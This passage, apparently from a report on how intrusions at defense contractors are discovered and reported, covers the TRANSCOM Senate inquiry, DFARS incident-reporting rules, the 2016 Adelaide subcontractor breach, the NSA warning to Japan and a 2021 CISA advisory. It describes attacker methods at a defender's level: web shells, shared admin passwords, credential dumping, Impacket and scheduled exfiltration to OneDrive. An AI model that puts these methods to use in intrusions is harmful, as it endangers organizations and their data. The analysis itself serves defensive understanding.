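The government's early statements do not settle whether the intruders stole anything. A Defense Department spokeswoman called the effect on the Pentagon "minimal" while officials were still helping Lockheed determine the extent of the attack, the Associated Press (2011) reported. Neither the Pentagon nor the Department of Homeland Security gave specifics. Art Coviello, RSA's executive chairman, told Congress that October that he knew of only one attack involving stolen RSA data and that it had failed, but he was relying on the victim's own report (Coviello, 2011, *Written Testimony*). Security experts doubted at the time that Lockheed had disclosed the full extent of the intrusion, according to SC Media's *RSA confirms Lockheed hack linked to SecurID breach*, though nobody has since produced evidence of a theft.

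Lockheed also had a commercial interest in the story. In 2012 one of its executives estimated that cybersecurity brought in 5 to 8 percent of the revenue of its information systems division, which had sales of $9.4 billion in 2011. That is roughly $470 million to $750 million a year, and the firm hoped to sell more of it to other companies. A story about its own method defeating a foreign government was good advertising. That doesn't make the story false, but it makes the lack of a second source more important.

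The evidence for who was responsible is even weaker. Coviello said that two groups working for a single nation state had broken into RSA, according to International Business Times' *SecurID maker says single nation behind data breach*. The Washington Times' *China linked to cyber-attack* (2011) cited an unnamed American intelligence official who said China was the main suspect in the attack on Lockheed. The evidence behind both claims is not public.

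Even if Lockheed's account is accurate, few of its suppliers could do what it did. Adegbite described a multimillion-dollar investment that made sense only for firms likely to attract this kind of attacker. McMahon said that attackers had turned to Lockheed's suppliers because the firm had strengthened its own network, and that some of those attacks had been "very successful". A supplier with a single IT employee, like the Australian firm that an intruder entered in 2016, has nobody to spare to investigate unusual file requests from a colleague's account.

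## US military transport contractors, 2012–2013: what a Senate inquiry counted

The public knows about the QinetiQ case because activists stole emails, and about the Lockheed case because the company chose to talk. In April 2013 the Senate Armed Services Committee took a more systematic approach. It studied the contractors of US Transportation Command (TRANSCOM), which moves American troops and equipment around the world, and asked both the firms and the government which intrusions they knew of. The committee counted about 50 successful intrusions or other incidents in a year. At least 20 were successful intrusions by state-linked groups. Officials attributed all of these to China, and TRANSCOM knew of two of them.

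Those totals combine two sets of data, which the committee gathered from different people about overlapping groups of firms. They are good evidence of how little TRANSCOM knew but weaker evidence of how the firms found their intruders, and they contain almost nothing on how long the intruders stayed.

### An airline as a target

TRANSCOM depends on commercial companies. Private airlines provide more than 90 percent of the military's passenger capacity and over a third of its bulk cargo capacity. Commercial ships carried 95 percent of its dry cargo in 2012. About 30 airlines belong to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, promising aircraft for wars and emergencies in return for preference in peacetime military business. Shipping companies have a similar agreement. TRANSCOM's commander estimated that over 90 percent of the information about these movements passes through unclassified systems.

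An intruder in an airline's network can learn who is flying where, or keep access for use in a war. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's press release *SASC investigation finds Chinese intrusions into key defense contractors*, Chinese military hackers took flight details and passwords for encrypted email from one reserve-fleet contractor in 2010, and in 2012 got into several systems aboard a commercial ship working for TRANSCOM.

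### Two counts that are easy to confuse

For the first count, the committee asked 11 contractors which intrusions they had experienced in roughly the first half of 2013. Six of the contractors were airlines in the reserve fleet, three were shipping companies, and two supported TRANSCOM's logistics systems. Eight said they knew of no intrusions. The other three reported 32 in total: 24 at one of the logistics support firms, four at the other, and four at an airline. The FBI or the Defense Department attributed 11 of the 32 to state-linked groups.

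For the second count, the committee gave the FBI a list of 79 TRANSCOM contractors and subcontractors and asked which of them the bureau had notified of an intrusion between June 2012 and May 2013. The FBI had notified 16: six airlines, two shipping companies and eight providers of technical and other support. Four of the 16 had received notice of two events, for a total of 20 events. Fifteen appeared to be state-linked, and nine of those were confirmed intrusions. The other six were incidents the FBI thought serious enough for a warning, though the intruder may not have got in.

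| | Survey of contractors | FBI notifications |
|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | 11 | 79 |
| Period | First half of 2013, plus one intrusion in August | June 2012 to May 2013 |
| Firms with an intrusion or event | 3 | 16 |
| Total | 32 intrusions | 20 intrusions or other events |
| State-linked | 11 | 15 |
| State-linked and confirmed as intrusions | 11 | 9 |
| Of these, known to TRANSCOM | 1 | 1 |

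The committee's headline figure of 20 is the 11 from the survey plus the FBI's nine confirmed intrusions. The FBI's 20 events are a different count, which includes five that were not state-linked. The "about 50" is apparently the sum of 32 and 20.

The two counts are hard to add together. The survey ran past the end of the committee's stated year and included an intrusion from August 2013. (Defense One's *After hacks* article, discussed below, wrongly changed the period to June 2013 through May 2014.) The committee also described the FBI's nine intrusions as "other" intrusions, separate from the survey's 11, but at least one is probably in both counts.

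The committee may have counted one intrusion twice, once from the FBI's data and once from the survey. By August 2013, TRANSCOM had received only two reports directly from contractors. One came from a shipping company and concerned an affiliate that was not among the 79 firms. The other came from an airline, which reported the intrusion out of "an abundance of caution". TRANSCOM knew of one intrusion in the FBI's data, and had learned of it directly from the contractor, so it was very likely the airline's. An airline had also reported the one intrusion TRANSCOM knew of from the survey, for the same reason. If these are the same intrusion, TRANSCOM knew of one rather than two, and the headline total should be 19. This may be why the committee's report gives "two" in its summary and "one" in its introduction. Either way, TRANSCOM had missed nearly all of the intrusions.

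### Who made the first call

The committee noted in a footnote to the FBI's numbers that the company had started the discussions with the FBI in "a small number of cases." The FBI presumably made first contact in the rest. This fits the pattern at QinetiQ, where the first warnings came from outside, and the evidence here covers 16 firms instead of one.

The FBI notified 16 contractors of intrusions, but this doesn't prove that they hadn't already known. A firm may have found its intruder and told nobody, or told a different agency. Nine of the 79 contractors belonged to the voluntary reporting program of DC3, the Pentagon's digital evidence center. In the same twelve months, seven of them sent DC3 reports of 146 incidents, mostly failed attempts and unusual activity. Ten of the incidents, at six firms, were successful intrusions into networks that held Defense Department information. The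 FBI had notified all six firms. DC3 could not match its records to the FBI's, so nobody can say whether those firms had noticed something before the FBI called or filed their reports because it had.

Neither count can give the share of intrusions that firms discovered for themselves, because both omit intrusions that neither the firms nor the FBI knew about. The committee's survey of contractors could include only intrusions the firms already knew about, and the FBI's list of notifications could include only those the FBI knew about.

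The survey suggests that firms differed greatly in their ability to detect intrusions. One logistics support firm accounted for 24 of the 32 intrusions, while eight of the 11 contractors reported none. Much of the gap is more likely due to that firm looking harder than to hackers preferring it as a target. The firm told the committee that it had dealt with the incidents and lost no data.

The committee asked how many intrusions had occurred and who knew about them, but not when each intruder got in. Its report gives no date of first access for any of the 20, so it doesn't show how long the intruders stayed hidden. The one precise interval it gives, four to nearly seven months, is the time one firm took to report its intrusions after discovering them.

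### How a warning failed to reach TRANSCOM

The FBI knew of 15 state-linked events at TRANSCOM's contractors, while TRANSCOM knew of one. Several other agencies could have passed this information on to TRANSCOM.

Under a 2011 agreement, the FBI had to tell the Defense Department when foreign hackers targeted a company it knew was a defense contractor. News about TRANSCOM's contractors would go to the Air Force Office of Special Investigations, because the Air Force administers TRANSCOM. If the firm held a security clearance, the news would also go to the Defense Security Service, which oversaw such firms. Either agency then needed the FBI's permission to tell anyone else in the department. The Air Force investigators knew of 11 of the 15 events. The Defense Security Service could confirm seven state-linked intrusions at the same companies, but its records were too incomplete to show whether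 they were the same intrusions. Neither agency asked the FBI for permission to tell TRANSCOM about any of these intrusions.

The agencies had not connected the victims with TRANSCOM. The FBI was still loading the full list of cleared contractors into its database, and even when it recognized a contractor, it might not know which part of the military the firm worked for. TRANSCOM could have solved this by sending the agencies a list of its contractors, but it first did so on 30 January 2014, when the committee had almost finished its work. That list had 80 names and didn't mark the ones whose loss would hurt most in a war. The Air Force investigators told the committee that most of the reports they saw described only malicious emails and didn't indicate why the hackers had picked the victim. Without a clear link to the Air Force, the investigators gave priority to other cases.

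DC3 normally removed victims' names from the reports it circulated, and released a name only if another agency asked in writing and gave a reason. TRANSCOM never asked, saying that without the names it could not tell which reports concerned its own contractors and so had no grounds for a request.

TRANSCOM said that information-sharing rules had at times kept it from learning about victims. The committee reviewed those rules and found none that should have done so. The agencies needed permission to share information in some cases, and DC3's agreement with its member firms had an exception for national security. The information went unshared mostly because nobody had worked out who needed it.

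### What the contractors thought they had to report

TRANSCOM could also learn about intrusions from the firms themselves. It began adding a reporting clause to its information technology contracts in 2010 and to its transport contracts in October 2012. More than 80 companies were subject to the clause, and they had produced the two reports already described. Both firms that reported told the committee that their contracts had not required them to do so.

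The clause opened by requiring firms to report suspected intrusions that "affect DOD information" on their unclassified systems. It then listed three kinds of reportable event: an intrusion that appeared to be an advanced persistent threat, one in which the intruder took, altered or destroyed Defense Department data, and unauthorized access to a system that held such data. TRANSCOM meant the clause to cover any unauthorized access to such a system, which fits the third item. The contractors relied on the opening sentence. One airline thought it had to report only if an intruder did something to the data, such as copying or corrupting it. Another thought the clause applied only to nonpublic information. None of the contractors that discussed the clause with the committee read it as TRANSCOM did.

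The two logistics support firms had more unusual reasons for not reporting to TRANSCOM. TRANSCOM had included the reporting clause as an option in its contract with the firm that had 24 intrusions, but never exercised it. The other firm was apparently the prime contractor mentioned earlier, which read the clause as covering only break-ins at one subcontractor's network. TRANSCOM called that reading unreasonable. Both firms reported to DC3 instead, though the second took four to nearly seven months. DC3's voluntary program asked for a first report within 72 hours of discovery, or as soon as reasonably practicable after that.

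Some firms also could not tell what kind of intruder they had, which limits the usefulness of requiring them to report state intruders. The FBI told one firm orally that an advanced persistent threat was behind its intrusion, but the firm could not confirm that the incident met the definition in its contract. Another firm had four intrusions and found too little evidence in its own systems to classify them. The Defense Department later told the committee that all four were state-linked.

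Even if contractors had read the clause correctly, it would have left a gap, because it applied only to systems that held Defense Department information. Many airlines in the reserve fleet fly few or no military flights in peacetime and keep little military data, so an intruder could spread throughout an airline's commercial network without triggering a report. TRANSCOM relied heavily on such airlines. It scores the aircraft that each airline promises, and the committee found that more than 57 percent of the 2011 points for long-range international passenger flights belonged to airlines for which reserve-fleet flying was under 0.01 percent of their business that year.

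In October 2014 the FBI sent industry a notice, *USTRANSCOM Contractors Vulnerable to Cyber Targeting* (2014). It gave several explanations for TRANSCOM's ignorance of the intrusions, all of them about the contractors, who had failed to report intrusions or attempts, failed to detect successful attacks, or dismissed attempts as isolated or insignificant, much as QinetiQ's managers had done. The notice did not mention that the FBI itself had known of 15 state-linked events. It was right that some attacks went undetected, and no reporting clause deals with those. It also acknowledged that the extent of similar activity by countries other than China was unknown.

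### The rules that followed

Soon after the committee released its report in September 2014, TRANSCOM's commander, General Paul Selva, said the command would require contractors to report breaches, according to Defense One's *After hacks, Transcom to require contractors to report data breaches*. TRANSCOM had already been putting such a requirement into contracts for four years. In July 2015, Selva told the committee that the command now had an FBI liaison at its headquarters, according to FCW's *Transportation Command upbeat in cyber progress report*. The liaison was probably the more useful change, because it put someone who could see the FBI's cases next to people who knew the contractors.

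In the defense act for fiscal year 2015, Congress also required the Pentagon to choose one office to receive reports. The same section, now section 391 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, required "operationally critical" contractors, including providers of airlift and sealift, to report each cyber incident on their networks. An incident includes a "potentially adverse effect" on a system, even if the system holds no military data, which addresses the committee's point about the airlines. An earlier law had already required the Pentagon to make cleared contractors report successful break-ins.

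The number of rules was growing by December 2014, when Inside Government Contracts' *DoD to Impose Yet Another Form of Rapid Reporting Requirements* (2014) warned that one breach could require a firm to report under several of them. In August 2015 an interim Department of Defense rule implemented both laws in a single contract clause, 252.204-7012 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's procurement rules. Further regulations followed, including a final rule from the Department of Defense (2016) that took effect that November.

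*Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), the current DFARS text, requires a contractor to report an incident within 72 hours of discovering it if it affects a system that handles sensitive but unclassified defense information, the information itself, or the firm's ability to provide support that its contract identifies as operationally critical. The contractor must send any malicious software it isolates to DC3 and keep copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days after the report, in case the Pentagon wants to examine them. It must also include the same requirements in subcontracts that involve such information or support.

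The clause fixes several of the faults the committee found. A firm no longer has to decide whether its intruder works for a government, because the clause applies whoever he is. The third trigger covers companies that hold little military data, but it is still narrower than the law behind it, since the incident has to affect the firm's ability to do the work. An airline reading the clause narrowly could argue that a spy hidden in its commercial network has no such effect until he acts.

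### Seventy-two hours from when?

In *DOD Cybersecurity* (2022), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed how the rule had worked. DC3 received over 1,500 mandatory reports from September 2015 to the end of 2021. From a sample, GAO estimated that firms filed 51 percent of them more than four days after discovery, and 20 percent more than 20 days after. GAO allowed four days instead of three because the data gave only dates. In an estimated 55 percent of reports, the firm did not know whether the attack had succeeded. DC3 could not enforce the deadline; that was up to the official in charge of each contract.

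Some reports were late because of disagreement about what counts as discovery, which the clause doesn't define. DC3 officials told the auditors that some companies counted from the end of an internal review that confirmed the incident, which delayed reports by several weeks. Other companies didn't report what they found. In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds network software. According to DC3, several defense firms saw the code on their systems but did not report it because they had not seen it run or take data. They probably should have, since the clause covers potential harm. DC3's instructions in *Report a Cyber Incident* call for only as much information as a firm can obtain in 72 hours, so firms don't need to finish investigating before they report.

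The reporting deadline for the invented antenna firm in the first section depends on how "discovery" is defined. The FBI phoned on 10 November, and the firm's specialists confirmed the intrusion on 20 February. The report was due on 13 November if the call counts as the discovery, but not until 23 February if the confirmation does. In the second case, the firm broke no rule by doing nothing over the winter.

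Like the Senate committee eight years earlier, the auditors also found that agencies were failing to pass on what they knew. Pentagon teams that monitored contractors' connections to the Pentagon's network recorded incidents in a system that did not notify DC3, and DC3's officials didn't know about those reports. GAO has since closed its recommendation on this because DC3 and US Cyber Command, which defends the military's networks, began exchanging incident reports in 2023. It has also closed its recommendation on late and incomplete reports, citing educational briefings for contractors and free security services but no new measurement of whether reports arrive faster.

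The clause has survived two large changes in 2026. The Pentagon rewrote its procurement rules from 1 February (Wiley, *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations*, 2026) but left this clause as it was, according to JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’*. On 13 July it suspended the next stage, due to start in November, of a program under which outside assessors were to check contractors' security. The memo implementing the suspension, from the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, keeps the clause's security requirements. Contractors must still report incidents, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), but for now most of them will judge for themselves whether their security is good enough to detect any. The government will carry out only selected assessments of its own, according to the law firm McDermott.

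A similar duty may soon apply to the government's other contractors. In June 2026 the council that writes the general federal procurement rules proposed that all contractors handling sensitive unclassified information report incidents within 72 hours of discovery, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Framework as Part of Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026). A January 2025 draft had allowed eight hours. Industry objected, and the council changed the limit to match the Pentagon's, according to Ward & Berry's *The FAR Overhaul’s CUI Rule Heads to Formal Rulemaking*.

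The reporting deadline hardly matters for a long intrusion. If an intruder stayed hidden for 393 days, the average Mandiant gives for the BRICKSTORM program, the government would hear about it on day 393 or 394 under the eight-hour draft and on day 396 under the 72-hour rule. The eight TRANSCOM contractors that knew of no intrusions would have had nothing to report under either.

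## An Australian aerospace subcontractor, 2016: a tip from a partner organization

In July 2016 an intruder got into the network of an aerospace engineering firm in Adelaide that had about 50 employees and one person to run its computers. The firm didn't know, so it would also have had nothing to report. At the start of November an unnamed "partner organisation" that had known since July alerted the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, and ASD told the firm. In the meantime, the intruder had copied out about 30 gigabytes of data, including restricted technical information on the F-35 fighter and the P-8 patrol aircraft.

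The public learned of the case from two official disclosures on consecutive days. On 10 October 2017 the government released the Australian Cyber Security Centre's annual report. *ACSC Threat Report 2017* includes a two-paragraph case study that omits the firm's name, the partner's name and the date of entry. The next day Mitchell Clarke, who managed incident response at ASD, gave far more detail at a conference in Sydney. According to BuzzFeed News, the freelance journalist Stilgherrian was apparently the only person to record the talk, and shared the recording with other reporters. Most of the press coverage therefore rests on one speech. ASD's director had approved the speech, but emails that BuzzFeed News obtained show that the Defence Department's F-35 staff did not know what Clarke would reveal.

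### An easy way in

The intruder entered through the firm's IT helpdesk website, which anyone on the internet could reach. iTnews reported from the talk that the site's software was out of date and had a flaw that let visitors upload any file. He uploaded a web shell, a small program for controlling a web server remotely, and used it to bring in his other tools. One of these collected the passwords held on the server, including the one for its administrator account. Every machine at the firm had the same administrator account and password, so he now controlled all its Windows computers.

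He then accessed the domain controller, the server that checks everyone's login, and took every username and a hash, or scrambled version, of every password. Some of the accounts with the most access had simple passwords, which he could work out from the hashes. He logged in to almost every server and read the email of the chief engineer, the finance officer and a contracting engineer.

The flaw in the helpdesk software was about a year old, which Clarke said was not unusual even in government. The intruder did not need the flaw, because some of the firm's internet-facing services still had their default logins, with "admin" or "guest" as both username and password, according to Zeus News' *Secret F-35, P-8, C-130 data stolen in Australian defence contractor hack*, a copy of the first report of the talk. The firm had also passed the vetting for the International Traffic in Arms Regulations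 (ITAR), the American controls on exports of military technology. Clarke said an application usually ran to two or three pages and asked only basic questions about security.

The firm was four levels of subcontracting below the prime contractors, so the Australian government had no direct contract with it. Defence industry minister Christopher Pyne called it "a stretch" to blame the government for a small firm's lax security. The Strategist's *Outsourcing accountability?* (2017) countered that under Australia's security policy, the head of the Defence Department remains accountable for work the department contracts out. Pyne is right that the firm chose its own passwords, but every organization above it in the chain could have asked about them, and it seems none did.

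### What one IT employee could have noticed

The theft was crude. The intruder compressed and encrypted 30 gigabytes from the firm's internal document site, reducing the data to 8 gigabytes, and split it into two equal files named to look like pictures. He then put the files in a public folder on the web server and fetched them with a download manager.

At QinetiQ the intruders sent out the equivalent of about 80 megabytes a day in small packets. If the Adelaide intruder fetched both files on one day, he moved a hundred times as much. Simple monitoring of outbound traffic, such as an alarm on unusually large transfers, could have caught him, but none of the accounts mentions such an alarm.

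There was at least one other visible sign. The domain controller crashed nine hours after the intruder's tool copied the passwords from it. Servers crash for many reasons, and a lone administrator would naturally restart the machine and move on. The intruder's logins would also have looked ordinary, because he used real accounts. ASD installed its own software to record activity on the firm's machines, which suggests that the firm had nothing comparable.

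Clarke refused to blame the employee, saying one person could not have kept the whole network in order. He may not have been talking about the person who held the job in 2016. Zeus News reported that the IT employee was nine months into the role at the time of the intrusion, while iTnews reported that the "current" manager was nine months into it at the time of the talk. If iTnews is right, that manager arrived around January 2017, after the intruder had been found, and a predecessor ran the network in July 2016.

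### Three months of legal process

| Date | Event | Who knew by then |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-July 2016, or earlier | Intruder gets in | Only the intruder |
| About the end of July | Data starts to leave | The partner |
| Start of November | Partner alerts ASD and CERT Australia | The two agencies |
| Soon afterwards | Officials visit the firm | The firm |
| December | Repair begins | |
| October 2017 | Official report and Clarke's talk | The public |

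About 109 days passed between mid-July and the start of November. The partner learned of the intrusion at some point in July, so it knew for at least 93 of them. Clarke said the partner needed the time to go through "legal and regulatory processes" before it could tell ASD. He called the delay a poor outcome for the firm and for Australia, though much better than the partner never reporting the intrusion.

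A faster warning might not have saved the 30 gigabytes, since the intruder began copying out data at about the time the partner noticed him. The Strategist reports that he stole the 30 gigabytes over three months, but the archive that ASD reconstructed looks like the product of a single operation. A faster warning would have cut short his access to everything else. The Australian Cyber Security Centre found that he was still active on the network when it learned of him in November.

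### The visit

ASD went to the firm with CERT Australia, the government's contact point for businesses on cybersecurity, as soon as the partner allowed it. The officials turned up one morning without credentials, saying they were from Canberra and wanted to talk about a problem. The staff rang both agencies' hotlines to check, and each time were told that nobody was coming and that it was definitely a scam. Clarke did not explain how the officials eventually persuaded the firm.

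The investigators asked the firm to leave the intruder alone while they worked out what he had done. They had a year of monthly server backups, which let them look back past the date of entry. By luck, the crash of the domain controller had also left a file containing output from the intruder's password tool, and the command that compressed the stolen data was still in the memory of a server that had been running since the theft. Clarke said his team often finishes a case without knowing what an intruder took, or whether he took anything.

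The New Daily dates the start of the repair to December. RNZ and Daily Sabah (2017) report that the government helped end the attack in November, but that was the month of the tip, and ASD's practice of watching before acting makes December more plausible. The firm took nearly all its systems offline to fix them, and ASD kept monitoring afterwards in case it had missed something. Nobody has published the date the intruder lost access.

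### Who found the intruder

The firm did not report the intrusion, though readers of the official report could easily assume it did. It mistook the responders for scammers, which it would hardly have done if it had called for help. The Centre stated that industry had reported 58 percent of the industry incidents it responded to and that the Centre had detected the other 42 percent. This case is presumably counted in the 42 percent, but the Centre did not detect it, although Daily Sabah wrote that it "found" the attack. Clarke credits the partner, in an account that is more detailed than any other and does not flatter his own agency.

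The partner's identity is unknown. The only official hint came the day after the talk, when Pyne said on radio that the tip had come "by a prime" contractor, according to iTnews' *Defence contractor did not lose classified info*. A ZDNet column, *Blaming government for defence contractor's lax cybersecurity 'a stretch'* (2017), concluded that the partner was apparently a prime and "not an intelligence organisation", but it gives no evidence beyond Pyne's remark.

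Pyne's remark suggests that the partner was most likely a prime contractor. It could also have been a foreign intelligence service, though nobody has produced direct evidence of that. Two details would fit either one. The partner knew that 8 gigabytes of encrypted data had left the firm and roughly which server the data had come from. An intelligence service might have learned this by watching the intruder's own machines, while a prime contractor could have found the same intruder when investigating an attack on itself, or heard about the theft from a government. The partner also needed months of legal clearance, and a prime contractor's lawyers would have had to consider export rules and contracts.

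### Who the intruder was

No official has publicly blamed a state. Clarke's team named the intruder "APT Alf", after a bad-tempered character in an Australian soap opera, and iTnews reported that the intruder was believed to be "an APT group or nation state group". But David Wroe, a newspaper reporter who worked from the recording, understood Clarke to mean that a criminal group was also possible. Wroe notes that Chinese hackers reportedly make wide use of China Chopper, the web shell found on the firm's servers. Like the tools at QinetiQ, this is weak evidence of who the intruder was.

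Dan Tehan, the minister responsible for cybersecurity, told reporters that the intruder could have been a state or criminals and that "we're not 100 percent sure". Pyne added a third possibility, someone working for another company, according to Cyber Daily's *Defence responds to cyber attack incident* (2017). He also said that the government might know more than it would tell the public. Most of the stolen data concerned defense projects, which suggests a spy, but a thief who hoped to sell secrets might have taken the same files.

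Despite its title, SBS News' *Top secret information about fighter jets, navy ships stolen* quotes the Centre's spokesman calling the data commercially sensitive but unclassified. The spokesman's description is probably accurate, because export rules can restrict technical data that no government has classified. Even so, one stolen diagram of a new navy ship was detailed enough to show the distance between the captain's chair and the navigator's.

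### The American warning to Japan

A clearer example of a warning from an allied intelligence service comes from Japan, although the intruders there were in the government's own defense networks, not a contractor's. The account comes from a Washington Post story carried by Stars and Stripes (2023), for which reporters interviewed a dozen current and former American and Japanese officials, who spoke anonymously.

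By their account, the US National Security Agency (NSA) discovered in autumn 2020 that Chinese military hackers had deep and lasting access to Japan's classified defense networks. The NSA's head, General Paul Nakasone, flew to Tokyo with a senior White House official, Matthew Pottinger. They briefed the defense minister, who was alarmed enough to have them brief the prime minister too. The Japanese said they would look into it. Early in 2021 the new US administration found that the hackers were still there.

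US Cyber Command offered to send a team to help find and remove them. Japan was unwilling to have a foreign military on its networks, so the two governments agreed that Japanese companies would examine the systems and American specialists would review the results. In autumn 2021 the Americans received new information that Japan had made little progress. That November Anne Neuberger, the White House's senior cybersecurity official, led a second visit, about a year after the first.

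Neuberger could not say how American agencies knew about the hackers, because that would have exposed the agencies' sources. She tried to reassure her Japanese hosts that the United States was not inside their networks. They had reason to wonder, since WikiLeaks had revealed in 2015 that the NSA had spied on Japanese cabinet members. An intelligence service can often see an intrusion in an ally's network only by spying on the hackers or on the ally, and it can rarely prove which it did. South Korean police, who later warned several defense firms of intruders, did not face that suspicion.

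Japan has neither confirmed nor denied the intrusion. When the story appeared in August 2023, Chief Cabinet Secretary Hirokazu Matsuno declined to give details and said the government had not confirmed that any security information had leaked, according to Radio Free Asia's *Tokyo downplays US report of Chinese military hack on Japan*. The Independent's *Japan refuses to confirm if China hacked its defence networks* reported that Defense Minister Yasukazu Hamada said the same of his ministry's classified information. Arab News Japan overstated Matsuno's words as a denial of any leak. A government can truthfully say it has not confirmed a leak if its logs are too poor to show one. The Pentagon said it was confident about sharing intelligence with Japan, according to Reuters (2023), though the Post's sources had described American worries about doing so.

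The Post doesn't say when the hackers got in or when they were removed, so readers can't calculate the dwell time from its report. Japan has since set up a cyber command that monitors its networks around the clock, and plans to spend $7 billion on cybersecurity over five years.

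## A US defense organization, 2021–2022: a year of access reconstructed from logs

CISA's *Impacket and Exfiltration Tool Used to Steal Sensitive Information* (2022) traces intruders through an unnamed American defense organization's network from January 2021 to January 2022, but doesn't explain how anyone first noticed them. By contrast, in the Japanese case from the previous year, the public knows who raised the alarm but not when the hackers got in. CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, helps American companies and civilian government bodies protect their networks. It published the advisory with the FBI and the NSA on 4 October 2022.

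CISA's staff worked on the network from November 2021 through January 2022, alongside a private company the organization had hired. They concluded that probably more than one advanced group had been inside. This evidence is more direct than the leaked emails about QinetiQ because CISA examined the victim's logs. But CISA was writing to help other defenders recognize the same methods, so its account describes the intruders' actions in detail and includes little about who knew of the intrusion.

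### January and February: an administrator who read other people's mail

Some of the intruders reached the organization's Microsoft Exchange email server as early as mid-January 2021. Within four hours they had explored it and searched mailboxes. They also used a stolen administrator account to reach the interface through which other programs read mail, and they used the same account when they returned in early February. Both times they connected through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's real address.

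The server's logs still held traces of these visits when CISA examined them. CISA advises defenders to look for logins from places where the user is not, pairs of logins too far apart for one person to have traveled the distance in the time between them, and one IP address used to log in to several accounts. It warns that staff who use VPN services will set off false alarms. A small security team could start with administrator accounts, which few people have and which CISA says should be used sparingly. If someone uses one of these accounts to log in through an unfamiliar VPN and starts searching other people's mail, it would be worth phoning the administrator to check.

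Starting four days after their February return, the intruders spent three days typing commands on the network. They learned its layout and copied sensitive contract documents from shared drives. They compressed the files, split them into pieces of about 3 megabytes and stored the pieces in a debugging folder on the email server. They renamed the compression program to look like software from VMware, a common supplier of business software. On the third day they deleted compressed files.

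Such pieces, like the small packets at QinetiQ, are hard to catch on their way out. But the intruders first gathered them in a debugging folder on an email server, where contract documents don't belong. Software that records which programs run on each machine could also have flagged a compression tool running under another product's name. The email server was an ordinary computer that could run such software, unlike the network devices where some other intruders hide.

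During those three days, the intruders shut down a program that CISA thinks was probably a security feature. CISA could not tell which one from the records, because the command identified the program only by a number, and Windows assigns a new number each time a program starts.

### March and April: web shells and an office machine's account

In early March somebody exploited four flaws in the Exchange software and installed 17 web shells, the kind of small remote-control program that the Adelaide intruder had used. Later that month intruders put a hidden-access program called HyperBro on the email server and two other machines. Regularly comparing the server's files with a clean copy would have exposed the web shells, since each was a new file on a server whose software changes only when it is updated.

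In April the intruders used Impacket more, a freely available toolkit they had first tried in February. It lets anyone with a working password run commands on other Windows machines through the same channels administrators use, so its traffic can look like maintenance.

With stolen credentials and this toolkit, the intruders took over an account belonging to the organization's multifunction printers. They used the account to log in to webmail from several outside addresses. Then they gave it permission to open other users' mailboxes, under a label that sounded like routine record-keeping.

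This may have been the clearest signal the organization missed. A printer's account might need to send scanned pages by email, but it never needs to read webmail from outside the building. A rule that such accounts may log in only from their own devices would have blocked the intruders and logged each attempt, much as Lockheed's access system did in 2011. CISA recommends watching for changes to an account's permissions, which would have caught the next step even without that rule.

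The intruders also read email through a former employee's account, mostly from servers they rented from one hosting company. CISA doesn't date these logins. Nobody had a legitimate reason to use the account, so a single login should have triggered an alarm. It would have been even simpler to close the account when the employee left.

### July to October: uploads at set hours

From late July to mid-October 2021, the intruders took what CISA calls the "remaining" sensitive files. "Remaining" implies that they had already taken others, but CISA doesn't say when they took the February documents.

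For this last stage they used a program called CovalentStealer, which they had adapted to this victim. Its settings contained stolen login details and the locations of the files they wanted. According to CISA's *MAR-10365227-1.v1*, a technical analysis of the program, the settings also fixed when it could upload and how fast. The program skipped image files, compressed office documents, encrypted everything it collected and sent it to a folder on OneDrive, Microsoft's ordinary file-storage service.

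Virus scanners would probably not have helped. CISA analyzed four versions of the program. The scanners it used found nothing in two of them, and only one product flagged each of the others. The intruders had also locked two versions to the machines they ran on, so that a copy would not unpack on an analyst's computer.

An alarm on unfamiliar addresses would also have failed, because many organizations use OneDrive every day. Some network filters can tell an employer's own OneDrive account from an outsider's, but CISA's description doesn't make clear whose account received the files. The schedule hid the uploads among normal traffic but also made them regular. An analyst could have found that pattern by adding up what each machine sent out over several weeks and asking why one uploaded documents at the same hours each day.

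Surprisingly, CISA's detection advice has no item on the uploads, which did the damage. It concentrates on logins, accounts, commands and unauthorized software. That may be sound for an organization with little staff time, since several of the account signals were easier to interpret than the uploads.

CISA doesn't state how much the intruders took, but the program kept encrypted lists of the files it had uploaded, with a digital fingerprint for each. One list is about 39,500 bytes long. Each fingerprint takes up 16 bytes, or 32 if stored as text, so the list probably covers between 1,200 and 2,500 files. Anyone who can decrypt such a list and still has the original documents can identify exactly which ones were uploaded. Investigators of the Adelaide intrusion had to rely on a server crash and a command left in memory to learn which files were taken.

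The program's build dates run from 30 June to 19 October 2021. The 19 October version left a list of files it had uploaded, so the theft may have continued slightly later than "mid-October" suggests. Build dates are weak evidence, though, because two of the helper programs have dates in 2083 and 2101.

### Several possible dwell times

The intruders still had access in mid-January 2022, probably through legitimate accounts. CISA had been working on the network for at least six weeks by then, and its analysts had written rules for detecting the upload program no later than 23 December. CISA may have left the intruders alone on purpose while it looked for every way they could get back in, or it may not yet have known which accounts they held. The advisory gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

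This report counts dwell time up to first notice. CISA doesn't say when that was, but it can't have been later than November 2021, when the response began. The table shows dwell time in days for three end points, taking "mid" as the 15th of the month and "early March" as the 5th.

| Where the clock stops | Entry in mid-January 2021 | Entry in early March 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads end, mid-October 2021 | 273 | 224 |
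| CISA's response begins, 1 to 30 November 2021 | 290 to 319 | 241 to 270 |
| Access ends, mid-January 2022 | 365 | 316 |

The middle row is the best estimate of how long the organization was unaware of the intruders. The top row would be right only if somebody noticed them just as the uploads stopped, and nothing in the advisory suggests that. The "year of access" comes from the bottom row, which includes the weeks when the organization knew about the intruders.

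The second column is included because the January and March intruders may have been different people. Like CISA, NSA (2022) says "likely multiple" groups were involved, and neither agency divides the activity among them. The March break-in is the best candidate for a second group's work, since someone who already had an administrator's password had less need to break in. But an intruder may also want a backup way in, so the case for two separate intruders is only moderate.

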